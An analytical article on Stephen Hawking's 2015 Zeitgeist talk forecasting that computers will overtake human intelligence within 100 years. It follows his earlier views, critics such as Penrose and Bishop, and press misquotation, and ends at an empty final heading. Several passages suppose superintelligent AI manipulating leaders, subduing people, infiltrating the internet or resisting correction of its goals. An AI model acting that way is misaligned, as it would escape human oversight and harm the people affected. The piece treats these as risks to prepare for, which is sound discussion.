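# Stephen Hawking's 2015 Google Zeitgeist talk on AI overtaking humans

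## What Hawking said about intelligent machines before May 2015

In May 2015 the British physicist Stephen Hawking told an audience at Zeitgeist, Google's invitation-only conference near London, that computers would probably overtake human intelligence within 100 years. He also said that people would have to make sure such machines had "goals aligned with ours". AI researchers call this task alignment.

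Hawking was then one of the most famous scientists alive. He had held the Lucasian chair of mathematics at Cambridge, once Isaac Newton's, for three decades. The White House's *Millennium Evening Guest Lecturer Stephen Hawking* put worldwide sales of his book *A Brief History of Time* at 9 million copies. He studied black holes and tried to join quantum theory to gravity, but he was not an AI researcher. Motor neurone disease had left him unable to speak, so he lectured through a computer and a speech synthesiser. A question about that software later prompted his best-known sentence on AI.

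### Self-designing life and the race with computers

Hawking's interest in intelligent machines seems to have grown out of an interest in evolution. In the lecture *Life in the Universe*, Hawking (1996) defined life as an ordered system that can sustain and reproduce itself. This definition doesn't depend on chemistry, and he was willing to count computer viruses as alive. He estimated that human DNA had changed by about one bit of information a year as humans evolved from apes. Books had since become a far faster way to record what people knew, and he expected a phase of "self design" to follow, in which intelligent beings would redesign themselves. These beings might be people with altered genes, or machines sent to other stars that could build copies of themselves there and eventually replace DNA-based life. He described this prospect rather calmly, and the dangers he listed were nuclear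 war, an engineered virus and a runaway greenhouse effect.

Hawking discussed computers more fully on 6 March 1998, in a White House lecture that was part of a series on the coming millennium. The lecture was about the future of science, and most of it covered physics. But he also argued against the future shown in *Star Trek*, where technology has advanced and then stopped, and intelligent machines were part of his argument.

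In *Science in the Next Millennium*, Hawking said that the computers of the day were less complex than an earthworm's brain, so it was no surprise that they showed no intelligence. But they followed Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Hawking stated it as a doubling of speed and complexity every 18 months. He granted that this growth could not go on forever, but thought it would probably last until computers were about as complex as the human brain. He argued that if complicated molecules can make a person intelligent, equally complicated circuits can make a computer "act in an intelligent way", and that an intelligent computer could presumably design another with even greater complexity and intelligence.

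That last step is the basis of what others call an intelligence explosion, or the singularity, in which machines design better machines, which design still better ones, and ability grows rapidly. Hawking used neither term in the lecture and spent only a few sentences on the idea. His argument shows that nothing about circuits rules out intelligence, but not that a circuit as complex as a brain would be intelligent, since it might lack the right program. It also doesn't show how quickly the improvements would come once machines could design better ones.

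Hawking's timetable in 1998 was cautious. "Not much of this will happen in the next hundred years," he said, and he expected fundamental change only by the end of the millennium. "This" referred to growing complexity in both the "biological and electronic spheres", and he had just predicted that people would probably be able to redesign human DNA completely within a thousand years, even if laws forbade it. His forecast therefore covered biology as well as computers. For computers, it is hard to reconcile with his premise that Moore's law would hold until they matched the brain. A hundred years of doubling every 18 months is about 67 doublings, or growth by a factor of roughly a hundred billion billion, so computers would presumably match the brain well within the century. Perhaps he had the slower biological change in mind. Either way, he was much more reserved than at Zeitgeist 17 years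 later, when he said machines would probably overtake people within 100 years.

Hawking also said in the lecture that human beings would need to become more complex if biological systems were "to keep ahead of electronic ones". In 2001, the German magazine *Focus* asked him which was more likely to succeed mankind, robots with superior artificial intelligence or a race of genetically engineered superhumans. He answered that genetic engineering could improve people, but slowly, because it takes about 18 years to see what a change to the genes has done, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. He therefore saw "a real danger" that computers would develop intelligence and take over. He said people urgently needed a direct connection between brain and computer, so that the machines would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it.

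British newspapers reported this differently. In *Hawking*, a report for *The Independent*, Carrell (2001) wrote that Hawking wanted people to be genetically engineered to keep computers from overtaking them, and presented the brain link as an alternative. Paton Walsh's (2001) story in *The Observer* had the headline *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking*.

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had long predicted machines of more than human intelligence, replied within days in *Response to Stephen Hawking* (Kurzweil, 2001). He agreed that machine intelligence was accelerating but called the genetic remedy unrealistic. By the time the first engineered generation had grown up, he wrote, machines would already have surpassed humans. Altering the genes of adults would not help much either, because electronic circuits were already 100 million times faster than the brain's electrochemical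 circuits, and any brain built from DNA would keep that handicap. Kurzweil liked the brain link and had for years recommended one that used tiny robots to communicate wirelessly with neurons. But he thought even this would let people keep pace only until about the middle of the century, because the artificial part of such a hybrid mind would keep growing and the biological part would not. He disagreed with Hawking most sharply about whether to fear these developments. He thought people could shape the machines to reflect human values, "if only we could achieve a consensus on what those are".

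Much of the dispute over genes rested on a bad report. Kurzweil's website asked Hawking for his original English text, and its editor, Angelica (2001), published it in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, explaining that something had been lost in translation into German and back. In that text, Hawking said that genetic engineering would be slow and that the brain link was more urgent. Kurzweil now found the remarks closer to his own thinking. A month later, Highfield (2001), in *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything*, asked him a similar question for the *Daily Telegraph* and got an almost word-for-word identical answer. The genetic theme did come from Hawking, though. *The Independent* reported that he recommended genetic change so that biological systems would "remain superior to electronic ones". His English text contains no such sentence,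 but the White House lecture has one very like it.

### Becoming a public voice on AI

Hawking began to feature regularly in arguments about AI only in spring 2014, when *The Independent* published an article by him, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek under a headline that ended "are we taking AI seriously enough?". Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, was the only one of the four from the field. Tegmark and Wilczek were physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Wilczek had a Nobel prize. The occasion for the article was *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film about a machine intelligence. The four wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be tempting but might be "our worst mistake in history".

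They sorted the risks by how far off they were. Armed forces were already considering autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Somewhat later, AI might bring the economy great wealth and great dislocation. Looking further ahead, they saw no law of physics that prevents matter from being arranged to compute better than a brain does. They raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion, crediting the idea to Irving Good in 1965 and the word "singularity" to Vernor Vinge. The result would be superintelligent AI, which far exceeds human ability at most intellectual work. It might outwit financial markets, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. They argued that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". Success in creating AI, they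 wrote, would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks.

Two things had changed since 2001. The authors wrote of "the coming decades", where Hawking in 1998 had talked of a millennium. And the remedy was different. His earlier advice had been to improve people, through their genes or through a wire to the brain. The 2014 article mentions neither and asks for research on the risks, which it says hardly anyone was doing outside four small non-profit institutes. (Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were advisers to one of the four, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, as Moss (2014) noted in announcing the article there.)

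It is hard to tell how much of the new emphasis was Hawking's own. The newspaper featured him most prominently, but Haggstrom (2014), who discussed the article on a Swedish blog that May, guessed that Tegmark had initiated it and done the writing, because an earlier piece by Tegmark was so similar in content and style. The guess rests only on that similarity, but it fits the text, which reads more like the writing of people who already worked on AI risk than like Hawking's lectures.

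The coverage exaggerated the article. Klee, in *Stephen Hawking did not just predict the end of civilization*, complained about a widely shared headline that said Hawking had warned AI could be our "worst mistake in history", and thought the "could" deserved italics. The headline's more obvious error was to present AI itself as the possible mistake, when the article had applied the phrase to dismissing the idea of intelligent machines.

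In December 2014 Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", as its article *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reported. He was showing a new communication system from Intel, with software from the British company SwiftKey that learned from his past writing and suggested his next word. The BBC's interviewer explained in *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?* that SwiftKey's part in the system prompted the question about AI. According to *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, a rebuttal by an AI specialist, the question was how far engineers had come towards creating AI. Hawking said that the primitive forms made so far had proved very useful, but he warned that full AI would take off on its own and redesign itself "at an ever increasing ...", while humans, limited by slow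 biological evolution, could not compete.

Hawking's reasoning in the BBC interview was nearly two decades old. In the 1996 lecture, he had said that genetically improved humans would be "improving themselves at an ever-increasing rate" and that ordinary humans "won't be able to compete" with them. In the interview, he replaced the improved humans with machines. He was not the first to fear a sudden take-off by machines. A contributor to The Conversation responded to the interview by quoting Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, who warned in 1967 that very intelligent machines might arrive within a month or so of the first serious ones, before anybody had experience of them. Hawking's interview made the case bluntly and brought it an audience. In the remarks the BBC quoted, he gave no date and no advice on what to do.

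Some replies were about timing. Ben Medlock, SwiftKey's co-founder, welcomed the intervention but said claims that full AI was imminent should be taken "with a big pinch of salt", because the founders of the field had been far too optimistic. Rollo Carpenter, who had built the chatbot Cleverbot, expected full AI within a few decades and thought people would stay in control of it for "a decently long time".

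In a deeper rebuttal, the specialist argued that computers would never reproduce the whole human mind, because they lack understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight. The first two points do little to weaken Hawking's claim, which required only that machines act intelligently and design better machines. A machine might do both without understanding or consciousness. The third point is more relevant, because it would limit what machines can do. Here the specialist relied on the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that mathematicians reach some of their proofs by means that no algorithm could follow. The specialist still accepted that AI might threaten humanity, through badly designed autonomous weapons that set each other off.

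A month later, Hawking signed a much milder statement. About 70 researchers met in Puerto Rico at the start of January 2015 at the invitation of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, and on 11 January the institute announced an open letter. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommended more research, in law and economics as well as computer science, on making capable AI systems robust and beneficial: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". That clause is the closest match to "goals aligned with ours" in anything Hawking signed or said before Zeitgeist.

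The letter repeated, almost unchanged, the 2014 article's sentence saying that "everything that civilisation has to offer" comes from human intelligence. It replaced the passage about the last event in history with a reference to "potential pitfalls". Hawking had written the 2014 article with one AI researcher and two physicists, but much of the field's leadership joined him in signing the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and the founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The milder wording may help to explain why they signed.

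The headlines conveyed little of the letter's mildness. Statt (2015) reported for CNET that experts had signed a letter "to Protect Mankind From Machines", and opened the article with a sociopathic supercomputer, though one that was decades away. The BBC's headline was *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, although the letter asked for research to expand. The BBC story was more accurate, but it included a clip from December of Hawking saying that humans would be superseded, a remark that was not in the letter.

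Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) was a furious reply to such stories. It objected that reporters kept quoting Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, neither of them an AI researcher, and had not called the people behind the letter. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, said one of its purposes had been to calm the press down. He said an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us", and he doubted the intelligence explosion because many problems get harder so fast that adding computing power does not bring an explosive gain in ability.

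That is a real objection to the step Hawking had assumed in 1998 with the word "presumably". But the article overstated how relaxed the organisers were. Musk then announced $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, which the institute would distribute as grants, and the author added a note conceding that he had underplayed the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence.

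## The talk of May 2015 and its argument

The Independent's *The great Google gathering*, a report on Google's annual Zeitgeist conference in 2012, described 400 delegates, including politicians, entrepreneurs and pop stars, at the Grove, a luxury hotel in Hertfordshire. Accounts of the 2015 conference place it in or just outside London and don't name the hotel. Hawking had also lectured at Zeitgeist in May 2011, on "Why Are We Here?", according to *Google Zeitgeist UK* (2011), a blog post by another speaker. The 2015 speakers listed in *Zeitgeist Minds*, by the booking agency All American Speakers, include Google's executive chairman Eric Schmidt, the philosopher Alain de Botton and the footballer David Beckham, but not Hawking. His listeners were influential, but probably few of them worked on AI.

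The talk most likely took place on 12 May. The technology site ProPakistani gave that date, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published its video of the talk, Hawking's *Theoretical Physicist* (2015), that day. In *Hawking AI speech*, Tegmark (2015) wrote on 13 May that Hawking "just gave" the talk. One university web page, *Stephen Hawking on A.I*, gives 30 March, which must be a mistake.

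The fullest text of the talk is a set of video captions that a blog reposted as *Making AI Could Be the Biggest and Last Event in Human History*. The blog doesn't say where Hawking was speaking, but the captions match, almost word for word, the long passages that the news site Tech Monitor quoted from Zeitgeist. In the captions, Hawking said AI would overtake humans "at some point in the next 100 years" and looked ahead to "coming decades", while Tech Monitor has "within the next 100 years" and "the coming decade". The captions are probably closer to what he said, because *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, a chapter of his 2018 book that reuses much of the talk, matches them on both points. No known record of the talk includes a question-and-answer session, and the captions end when Hawking thanks the audience for listening.

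### From the earthworm to the forecast

Hawking said his subject was the origin and destiny of intelligence, and began with physics. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total disorder always increases, but a small system can become more orderly if it increases the disorder of its surroundings by a greater amount. Living things do this and reproduce. DNA passes information from one generation to the next. More complex organisms take in information through eyes and ears, process it in a brain and act on it through muscles. He said that at some point this processing became so intelligent that life forms became conscious.

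The history matters to the rest of the talk, because it treats a brain as something that processes information, and his argument about computers depends on that. He went on to deny that humanity was the pinnacle of evolution. Here he borrowed from his own cosmology, in which the universe has no boundary, and said there should be no boundary to human endeavour either. That was a flourish, and nothing about machines follows from it. The argument itself has six steps:

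1. An earthworm's brain does not differ in kind from a computer.
2. Evolution implies that a human brain does not differ in kind from an earthworm's.
3. Computers can therefore, in principle, match human intelligence or exceed it.
4. Up to now, computers have doubled their speed and memory every two years.
5. Genetic engineering may also raise human intelligence, but not so fast.
6. Computers are therefore "likely to overtake humans in intelligence at some point" in the next 100 years.

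Hawking gave no evidence for comparing a worm to a computer and presented the comparison as his opinion. It is plausible enough if brains are information processors, since a worm senses its surroundings and moves in response, as a simple robot does. But anyone who believes that a worm has some faint experience that a circuit lacks won't accept the comparison.

Hawking's appeal to evolution is weaker than it looks, because small changes can add up to a difference in kind, as when water cools degree by degree and turns to ice. Human brains descend from much simpler ones through many small changes, so it would be odd if something wholly new had entered. But Hawking had just said that life forms became conscious, which sounds like a change in kind. Unless earthworms are conscious too, he had already accepted a large difference between their brains and ours.

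He also gave the earthworm argument at Imperial College London, according to *Stephan Hawking Talking About AI* (2024), a blog post about a recording of that session. The blogger objected that OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 is much more powerful than GPT-1 but does not differ from it in kind. The example shows that two things of the same kind can differ enormously in ability. But it supports Hawking's argument as much as it weakens it, because if quantity explains the gap between worms and people, computers might catch up with people by getting larger.

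Later in the talk, Hawking repeated a better argument from the 2014 article for the same conclusion, that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a brain. This argument doesn't rely on claims about worms or evolution, but it assumes that human intelligence is a form of computation. Roger Penrose, who had debated the nature of space and time with Hawking, rejected that assumption.

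### Penrose and Bishop on what computers lack

*Artificial Intelligence Versus Natural Intelligence* (Penrose, Severino and colleagues, 2022) presents Penrose's objection as he gave it at a conference in Milan in May 2018. He argued that the word "intelligence" implies understanding, and that understanding requires some awareness. Every present-day computer follows rules of the kind that Alan Turing described mathematically, and Penrose held that understanding does not come from following rules. One of his mathematical examples was Goodstein's theorem, about sequences of whole numbers that can climb to enormous values but always come back down to zero. He thought people can see that this is true by a kind of insight that no fixed procedure supplies.

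Penrose then looked for something in physics that could produce such insight. The only candidate he found was the collapse of the wave function, in which measuring a quantum system yields one definite result out of many possible ones. He held that no algorithm can reproduce this collapse. With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he suggested that consciousness arises from such collapses in microtubules, tiny structures inside neurons. On this theory, a computer would never understand anything, no matter how many times its speed doubled. Fabio Scardigli, who edited the book, concluded that Penrose saw no danger of intelligent machines taking over, and added that Hawking was well known for the opposite view.

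Penrose could nonetheless accept Hawking's remark about particles. He allowed that people might one day build a conscious device if it used the right quantum processes, but he disputed the claim that an ordinary computer could be conscious.

The best reply, which also answers the rebuttal of Hawking's BBC interview, is that machines may not need understanding to outperform people. Plotnitsky (1997) made this point in *Penrose's Triangles*, a review of an earlier book by Penrose that included a response from Hawking. In that book, Penrose described two chess problems that even mediocre players solve easily but that had defeated the computer Deep Thought. By the time the review appeared, Deep Thought's successor, Deep Blue, had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov through sheer calculation. Plotnitsky did not think one match settled the matter, but he raised the possibility that machines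 might perform even the most complex tasks better than people "without thinking". The neuroscientist Christof Koch similarly separates ability from experience in the summary of his lecture *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?*, where he says that conventional computers could in principle simulate human-level behaviour but would not experience anything.

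This reply does not answer Penrose's claim about mathematics, which concerns what machines can do as well as what they experience. But that claim rests on physics that nobody has yet worked out, and Plotnitsky notes that Penrose called it speculative. Results could also refute the claim about mathematics in a way that they could not refute a claim about inner experience.

Mark Bishop, the AI specialist who responded to Hawking's BBC interview, adopted Penrose's argument about mathematics and added two more in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*. The first is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a program answers questions about Chinese stories appropriately without understanding a word of them. In the second, his own "Dancing with Pixies", Bishop argues that if a robot has conscious sensations, then consciousness must be everywhere,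 even in a cup of tea. He finds that absurd and concludes that robots are not conscious. His arguments apply equally to the Zeitgeist claim that computers can match human intelligence.

The Chinese room is poorly suited to rebutting Hawking, because Searle grants that the program gives the right answers and denies only that it understands them. Bishop also conceded that if a program could reproduce every aspect of the human mind, a runaway process would eventually follow. He had already heard a similar forecast from his former boss, Kevin Warwick, who predicted in 1997 that robots with the brain power of insects would be followed by robots with that of cats, and then by machines as intelligent as people, which would subjugate us.

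The "artificial stupidity" in Bishop's title refers to his fear about autonomous weapons, which does not depend on any machine being cleverer than a person. Hawking can agree with Bishop about this danger, and at Zeitgeist he mentioned the flash crash of 2010, when computerised trading systems caused a sudden fall in the stock market, and asked what a similar crash would look like in defence. Bishop's danger is another reason to worry about AI, and it doesn't make AI less likely to overtake humans, as Hawking feared.

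The computer scientist Mark Humphrys disputed both Penrose's view that AI is impossible and Warwick's view that it is easy and will come soon in his lecture *The Hardest Problem in the History of Science* (2000). Hawking could likewise be right that computers can match people in principle but wrong about the date, which he based on Moore's law.

### The 100 years

If computers doubled in speed and memory every two years, they would double 50 times in a century. Since 2^50 is about 1.1 × 10^15, a computer in 2115 would have roughly a million billion times the speed and memory of one in 2015.

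People could not improve themselves nearly so fast. If it takes about 18 years to see what a genetic change has done, as Hawking had told *Focus*, a century leaves time for fewer than six rounds of trial and error. Intelligence is also hard to engineer. In a passage that appears in IEET's *Self-Designed Evolution*, Hawking explained that defects such as cystic fibrosis are fairly easy to correct because single genes control them, but that intelligence is different. His premise that genetic engineering is slower therefore looks sound. He did not mention the direct brain-computer link he had recommended in 2001, although it would make it harder to say whether AI had overtaken humans.

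It is less clear that the doublings would continue. At Zeitgeist, Hawking said only that computers had obeyed Moore's law "up to now", and he left out his 1998 warning that such growth could not go on indefinitely. If the doublings stopped after 20 years, computers would have improved about a thousandfold, instead of a million billion times.

Even a century of doublings would not be enough to predict when computers will overtake humans, because that also depends on how far behind they are now. Suppose, generously, that hardware is all that matters and that computers fall short of the brain by a factor of G. If their power doubles every two years, they catch up after 2 × log₂ G years. A thousandfold gap takes about 20 years to close, a millionfold gap 40 and a billionfold gap 60. The gap would have to be about 10^15 to take a century, and Hawking did not estimate it.

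Kurzweil put the number of connections in a human brain at a hundred trillion. As a rough check, starting from one connection and doubling every two years would take about 93 years to reach that number. Computer chips in 2015 already had billions of components, so by this count they would need only a few more decades. Chip components are not equivalent to brain connections, so this comparison is not a forecast. But if Hawking's premise about hardware were enough to determine a date, that date would apparently be well before 2115.

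Intelligence also need not rise in step with speed. A chess program that examines every legal continuation has about 35 moves to choose from at each turn. If its computer became a million billion times faster, it could search fewer than ten turns further ahead. Programmers get far more out of the same machine by having the program ignore unpromising moves, which is an improvement in method that Moore's law does not measure.

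Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, also spoke at the conference, about better methods. 33rd Square reported that he described programs that learn for themselves, including one that had taught itself to play Atari video games at a superhuman level. DeepMind was working on the board game Go and on 3D games, and Hassabis hoped eventually to build general-purpose learning machines, or "AI Scientists", that would help solve everything else. But he said researchers did not yet know very well how to give AI memory and imagination. He thought human-level AI was still several decades away and that the debate about it should start now.

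Hassabis's estimate is compatible with Hawking's, since "at some point" in the next 100 years covers any date up to 2115. Hassabis had better grounds for an opinion, because he knew which problems were still unsolved. Hawking cited Moore's law, but his figure seems to have been a judgement rather than a calculation from it. In 1998 he had assumed a faster doubling, every 18 months, and still expected little to happen within a century. By 2015 he assumed a slower doubling but forecast an earlier date. That October he acknowledged that AI researchers had no consensus on timing, in answers that appear in the Future of Life Institute's *hawking reddit ama on ai*.

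### What Hawking took from the 2014 article

After the forecast, Hawking reused material he had already published. Well over a third of the talk's roughly 1,200 words come from the 2014 article, often unchanged. That article exists in two slightly different versions. The Independent's *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* has "our worst mistake in history", while HuffPost's *Beware of Super Machines* (2014) has "our worst mistake ever". Hawking used the HuffPost wording at Zeitgeist.

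He repeated the passages on the benefits of AI, on its creation as the biggest and perhaps the last event in human history, and on the intelligence explosion. Elsewhere he made changes:

| Subject | 2014 article | Zeitgeist talk |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Militaries are considering the weapons | Militaries are considering an arms race in them |
| A treaty to ban them | The UN and Human Rights Watch have advocated one | The UN is debating one |
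| The economy | "great wealth and great dislocation" | "great prosperity and equality" |
| Superintelligent AI | It might develop weapons we cannot understand | It might subdue us with such weapons |
| Research on the risks | Little outside a few non-profit institutes | The same, but "this is now changing" |

The earthworm argument, the 100-year forecast and the sentence about aligned goals are not in the 2014 article. Whoever drafted the article, Hawking had already made the earthworm comparison in a 1998 lecture, so the forecast sounds more like him than the rest of the talk does.

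The change on jobs is puzzling. The article had credited its warning of dislocation to a book by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, and McAfee was on the speakers' list for the same conference. In the talk, Hawking said that AI might automate our jobs and bring "both" prosperity and equality, without explaining why automation would make people more equal. The captions are probably right to have "equality" rather than "inequality", since his 2018 chapter has it too, although the word "both" would suit a contrast better.

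The section on weapons was mostly new. Hawking said that supporters of autonomous weapons usually forget to ask where an arms race would end. He feared that cheap AI weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", which criminals and terrorists could buy on the black market. He asked whether people should arm advanced AI and entrust their defence to it if they were unsure that they could control it in the long run. The flash crash shows how quickly automated systems can go wrong together. Autonomous weapons are probably more dangerous, because nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards the way a stock exchange can cancel trades. Hawking wanted the arms race stopped at once.

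His question about defence connects two problems that he otherwise kept separate, as the 2014 article had: who controls AI in the short term, and whether anyone can control it in the long term. The first is the familiar problem of power, since a government or a criminal may use a working tool to do harm. The second arises even when the owners mean well, because they could lose control of the machine. Solving the second problem would not solve the first, because a machine that reliably obeyed its owner would be very useful to a tyrant.

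### When the work on alignment should start

Hawking immediately followed the forecast by saying that "when that happens", people will need to ensure that their computers have "goals aligned with ours". Taken literally, this implies that the work of alignment could wait until machines overtake people.

That would be a bad plan on Hawking's own account. The intelligence explosion he went on to describe would begin at about the time machines overtook people. People might then have little time to correct the machines' goals, and the machines might be able to resist. An essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) described a hypothetical computer that infiltrates the internet and manipulates the rest of the world, with goals "utterly orthogonal to human wishes". It would be too late to start alignment research at that point.

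The rest of the talk shows that he wanted people to prepare beforehand. He repeated the 2014 article's story of an alien civilisation that sends a message saying it will arrive in a few decades. He said that nobody would tell the aliens to call when they get here, but that people had been treating AI more or less that way. The story conveys the urgency well, though its timescale is shorter than the one he forecast for AI. It also misses the important difference that people build AI systems, and so have some chance to shape their goals, but could not choose what visiting aliens want.

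Near the end, he said that people "messed up repeatedly" with fire and then invented the fire extinguisher. With nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and strong AI, he said, they should plan ahead and get things right the first time, because they may have only one chance. He doubted that people could count on surviving their mistakes with superintelligent AI and trying again.

Hawking's sentence makes most sense as a statement of when the computers' goals must be right, so the work of getting them right has to come earlier. He said this work had begun, citing the January 2015 open letter and a research programme that the Future of Life Institute had just launched. He did not say how to give a machine the right goals, or whose goals he meant by "ours".

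## How the press reported the talk

Most news stories about Hawking's talk quoted only two or three sentences of it, which came from one reporter, Sam Shead of the technology site Techworld. His story, which also appears as CIO's *Stephen Hawking warns computers will overtake humans within 100 years*, gives the forecast as "Computers will overtake humans with AI at some within the next 100 years", with the word "point" missing after "some". Shead then quoted Hawking as saying that "we need to make sure the computers have goals aligned with ours", and that technology's growing power is in a race with people's wisdom in using it.

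### The missing word

The slip makes it easy to see where other stories got the quotation. MailOnline's *Our robot overlords will take over in 100 YEARS* (2015) printed it the same day, with the word still missing, and credited Techworld, as did Business Insider's *In the next 100 years 'computers will overtake humans'* (2015) and Silicon UK's *Robots To Seize Control In 100 Years, Says Stephen Hawking*. Sharon Gaudin's *Stephen Hawking fears robots could take over in 100 years*, in Computerworld, credited the website Geek, so her readers presumably got the sentence at third hand. Ubergizmo and HuffPost UK's *Stephen Hawking: Robots Will Be Our Masters In 100 Years* printed the same broken sentence without naming a source, and ProPakistani carried it too. HuffPost UK also joined the remarks about goals and about the race with a comma, as if Hawking had said them together, although most of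 the talk came between them.

Several people transcribing a recording are unlikely to have all dropped the word "point", which appears in the captions in *Making AI Could Be the Biggest and Last Event in Human History*. A video of the talk had been online since 12 May, but these writers evidently copied the quotation without checking it, so their seven versions add nothing to Shead's story as evidence of what Hawking said. A smaller sign of copying is that MailOnline and Silicon UK both repeated a phrase from Shead's description of the January 2015 open letter. Shead described it as a warning that AI development "should not go on uncontrolled", which is a poor summary because the letter asked for more research.

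Salon's *Stephen Hawking is still terrified of artificial intelligence* (2015) restored the missing word "point" without comment, though it quoted Shead by name further down. The sentence also appears with "point" restored in Tech.co's *Google’s Artificial Intelligence Speaks, and She’s a Woman*, from that summer, and on the university web page *Stephen Hawking on A.I*, which misdates the talk. Restoring the word removed the only visible sign that the quotation was inexact, but the sentence still differs from the talk in other ways.

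Computer Business Review, now Tech Monitor, quoted much more of the talk:

| | Captions of the talk | Techworld | Computer Business Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| How certain | "are likely to overtake" | "will overtake" | "are likely to overtake" |
| In what respect | "in intelligence" | "with AI" | "with intelligence" |
| When | "at some point in the next 100 years" | "at some within the next 100 years" | "within the next 100 years" |
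| The computers' goals | "we will need to ensure" | "we need to make sure" | "we need to make sure" |

Readers of Computer Business Review could follow Hawking's reasoning about evolution, Moore's law and genetic engineering. But its quotations stop at the benefits of AI, before he reached weapons, loss of control and the possibility that creating AI would be the last event in human history. Anyone who read only that story would have thought him rather hopeful. Its sentence about goals has the same wording as Techworld's, so the writer may have taken it from Shead, or both may have taken it from somewhere else.

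### From "overtake" to "take over"

Changing "are likely to" to "will" turned a probability into a certainty. Business Insider used "likely" in its introduction but "will" in the quotation below it. Changing "in intelligence" to "with AI" probably did more harm. Overtaking people in intelligence means becoming more intelligent than they are, but "overtake humans with AI" is vague, and a hurried reader could easily mistake it for "take over".

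In their headlines, MailOnline wrote of robot overlords, Silicon UK of robots seizing control, and HuffPost UK of robots as our masters, all in 100 years. ProPakistani reported that Hawking thought a "robot apocalypse" was possible. Ubergizmo went furthest, describing films in which machines become sentient and try to destroy the human race and reporting that Hawking had predicted this would happen within a century. Silicon UK, Ubergizmo and ProPakistani all mentioned the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, which was new at the time.

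Hawking gave a date only for computers becoming more intelligent than people. He was much more tentative about control, saying that "one can imagine" such technology "potentially subduing us". He also said that superintelligent AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to people. Headline writers took the 100 years from his forecast about intelligence and applied it to a takeover. The word "robot" does not appear in the captions.

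Without the reasoning, readers couldn't see that the forecast relied on Moore's law or ask whether that law would last, so they had to take the 100 years on Hawking's authority. Shead also left out the benefits, the story of the alien message, and the advice to plan ahead because there may be only one chance. He did add that Hawking wanted scientists to coordinate and communicate their advances carefully, which is at best a loose paraphrase. Most surprisingly, Techworld, MailOnline, Salon and Computer Business Review all omitted Hawking's most specific demand, which was to stop the arms race in autonomous weapons at once.

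Shead chose well what to keep, though. The sentence about aligned goals contains the talk's main practical point, and it appeared wherever the forecast did, so even readers drawn by the idea of robots taking over read that the computers' goals would have to match ours. That sentence is hard to reconcile with some of the other coverage, such as Ubergizmo's claim that Hawking had predicted machines would try to destroy humanity. If he had predicted that, he would have had little reason to ask people to get the machines' goals right.

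Shead also kept the distinction between who controls AI in the short term and whether anyone can control it in the long term. Hawking had raised both questions, but MailOnline wrongly reported that people should worry about the second "rather than" the first.

Five days after the talk, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written a book on superintelligence, gave a similar forecast at a conference in Oxford. CIO's *Nick Bostrom supports Stephen Hawking's AI predictions* (2015) reported that he saw a "decent probability" that machines would outsmart humans within 100 years, and that he called this a long time, given that computers were not yet 100 years old. But the article's opening sentence had Bostrom saying that machines "will overtake humans". This omitted his "decent probability", just as coverage of the talk had omitted Hawking's "likely".

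### Was this coverage typical?

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) provides the best evidence on how newspapers wrote about AI in these years. Fast and Horvitz collected every article the *New York Times* had published since January 1986, more than 3 million, and picked out the just over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers rated how far each paragraph concerned AI and how optimistic it was, and marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed.

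Discussion of AI rose steeply from late 2009. Throughout the 30 years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one. But the share of articles about AI that raised the fear of losing control of it more than tripled between the 1980s and recent years. One 2015 article quoted in the study describes Hawking and Musk as worried about machines that make decisions without morality.

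The tripling started from a low level. The researchers found only 231 mentions of losing control in the whole period. To avoid missing any, they counted a paragraph if at least one of three workers had marked it as mentioning this fear. When they tested this rule on mentions of military uses of AI, another fear, about a fifth of the paragraphs it caught were false alarms. Requiring two votes would have removed the false alarms but missed about 40% of the genuine cases. The figures for any one year are therefore unreliable, but the trend is probably real, because a program trained on the workers' labels found a similar rise in posts on the discussion site Reddit between 2010 and 2015.

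By this measure, the stories about Hawking reflected a growing worry about AI but were gloomier than most coverage. But a story about a warning is bound to be gloomier than one about a new search engine, and a study of one American broadsheet can't show how MailOnline or a gadget blog usually wrote about AI. Fast and Horvitz also didn't check whether quotations were accurate, and misquotation was the worst fault in the coverage of the talk.

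### Andrew Ng and overpopulation on Mars

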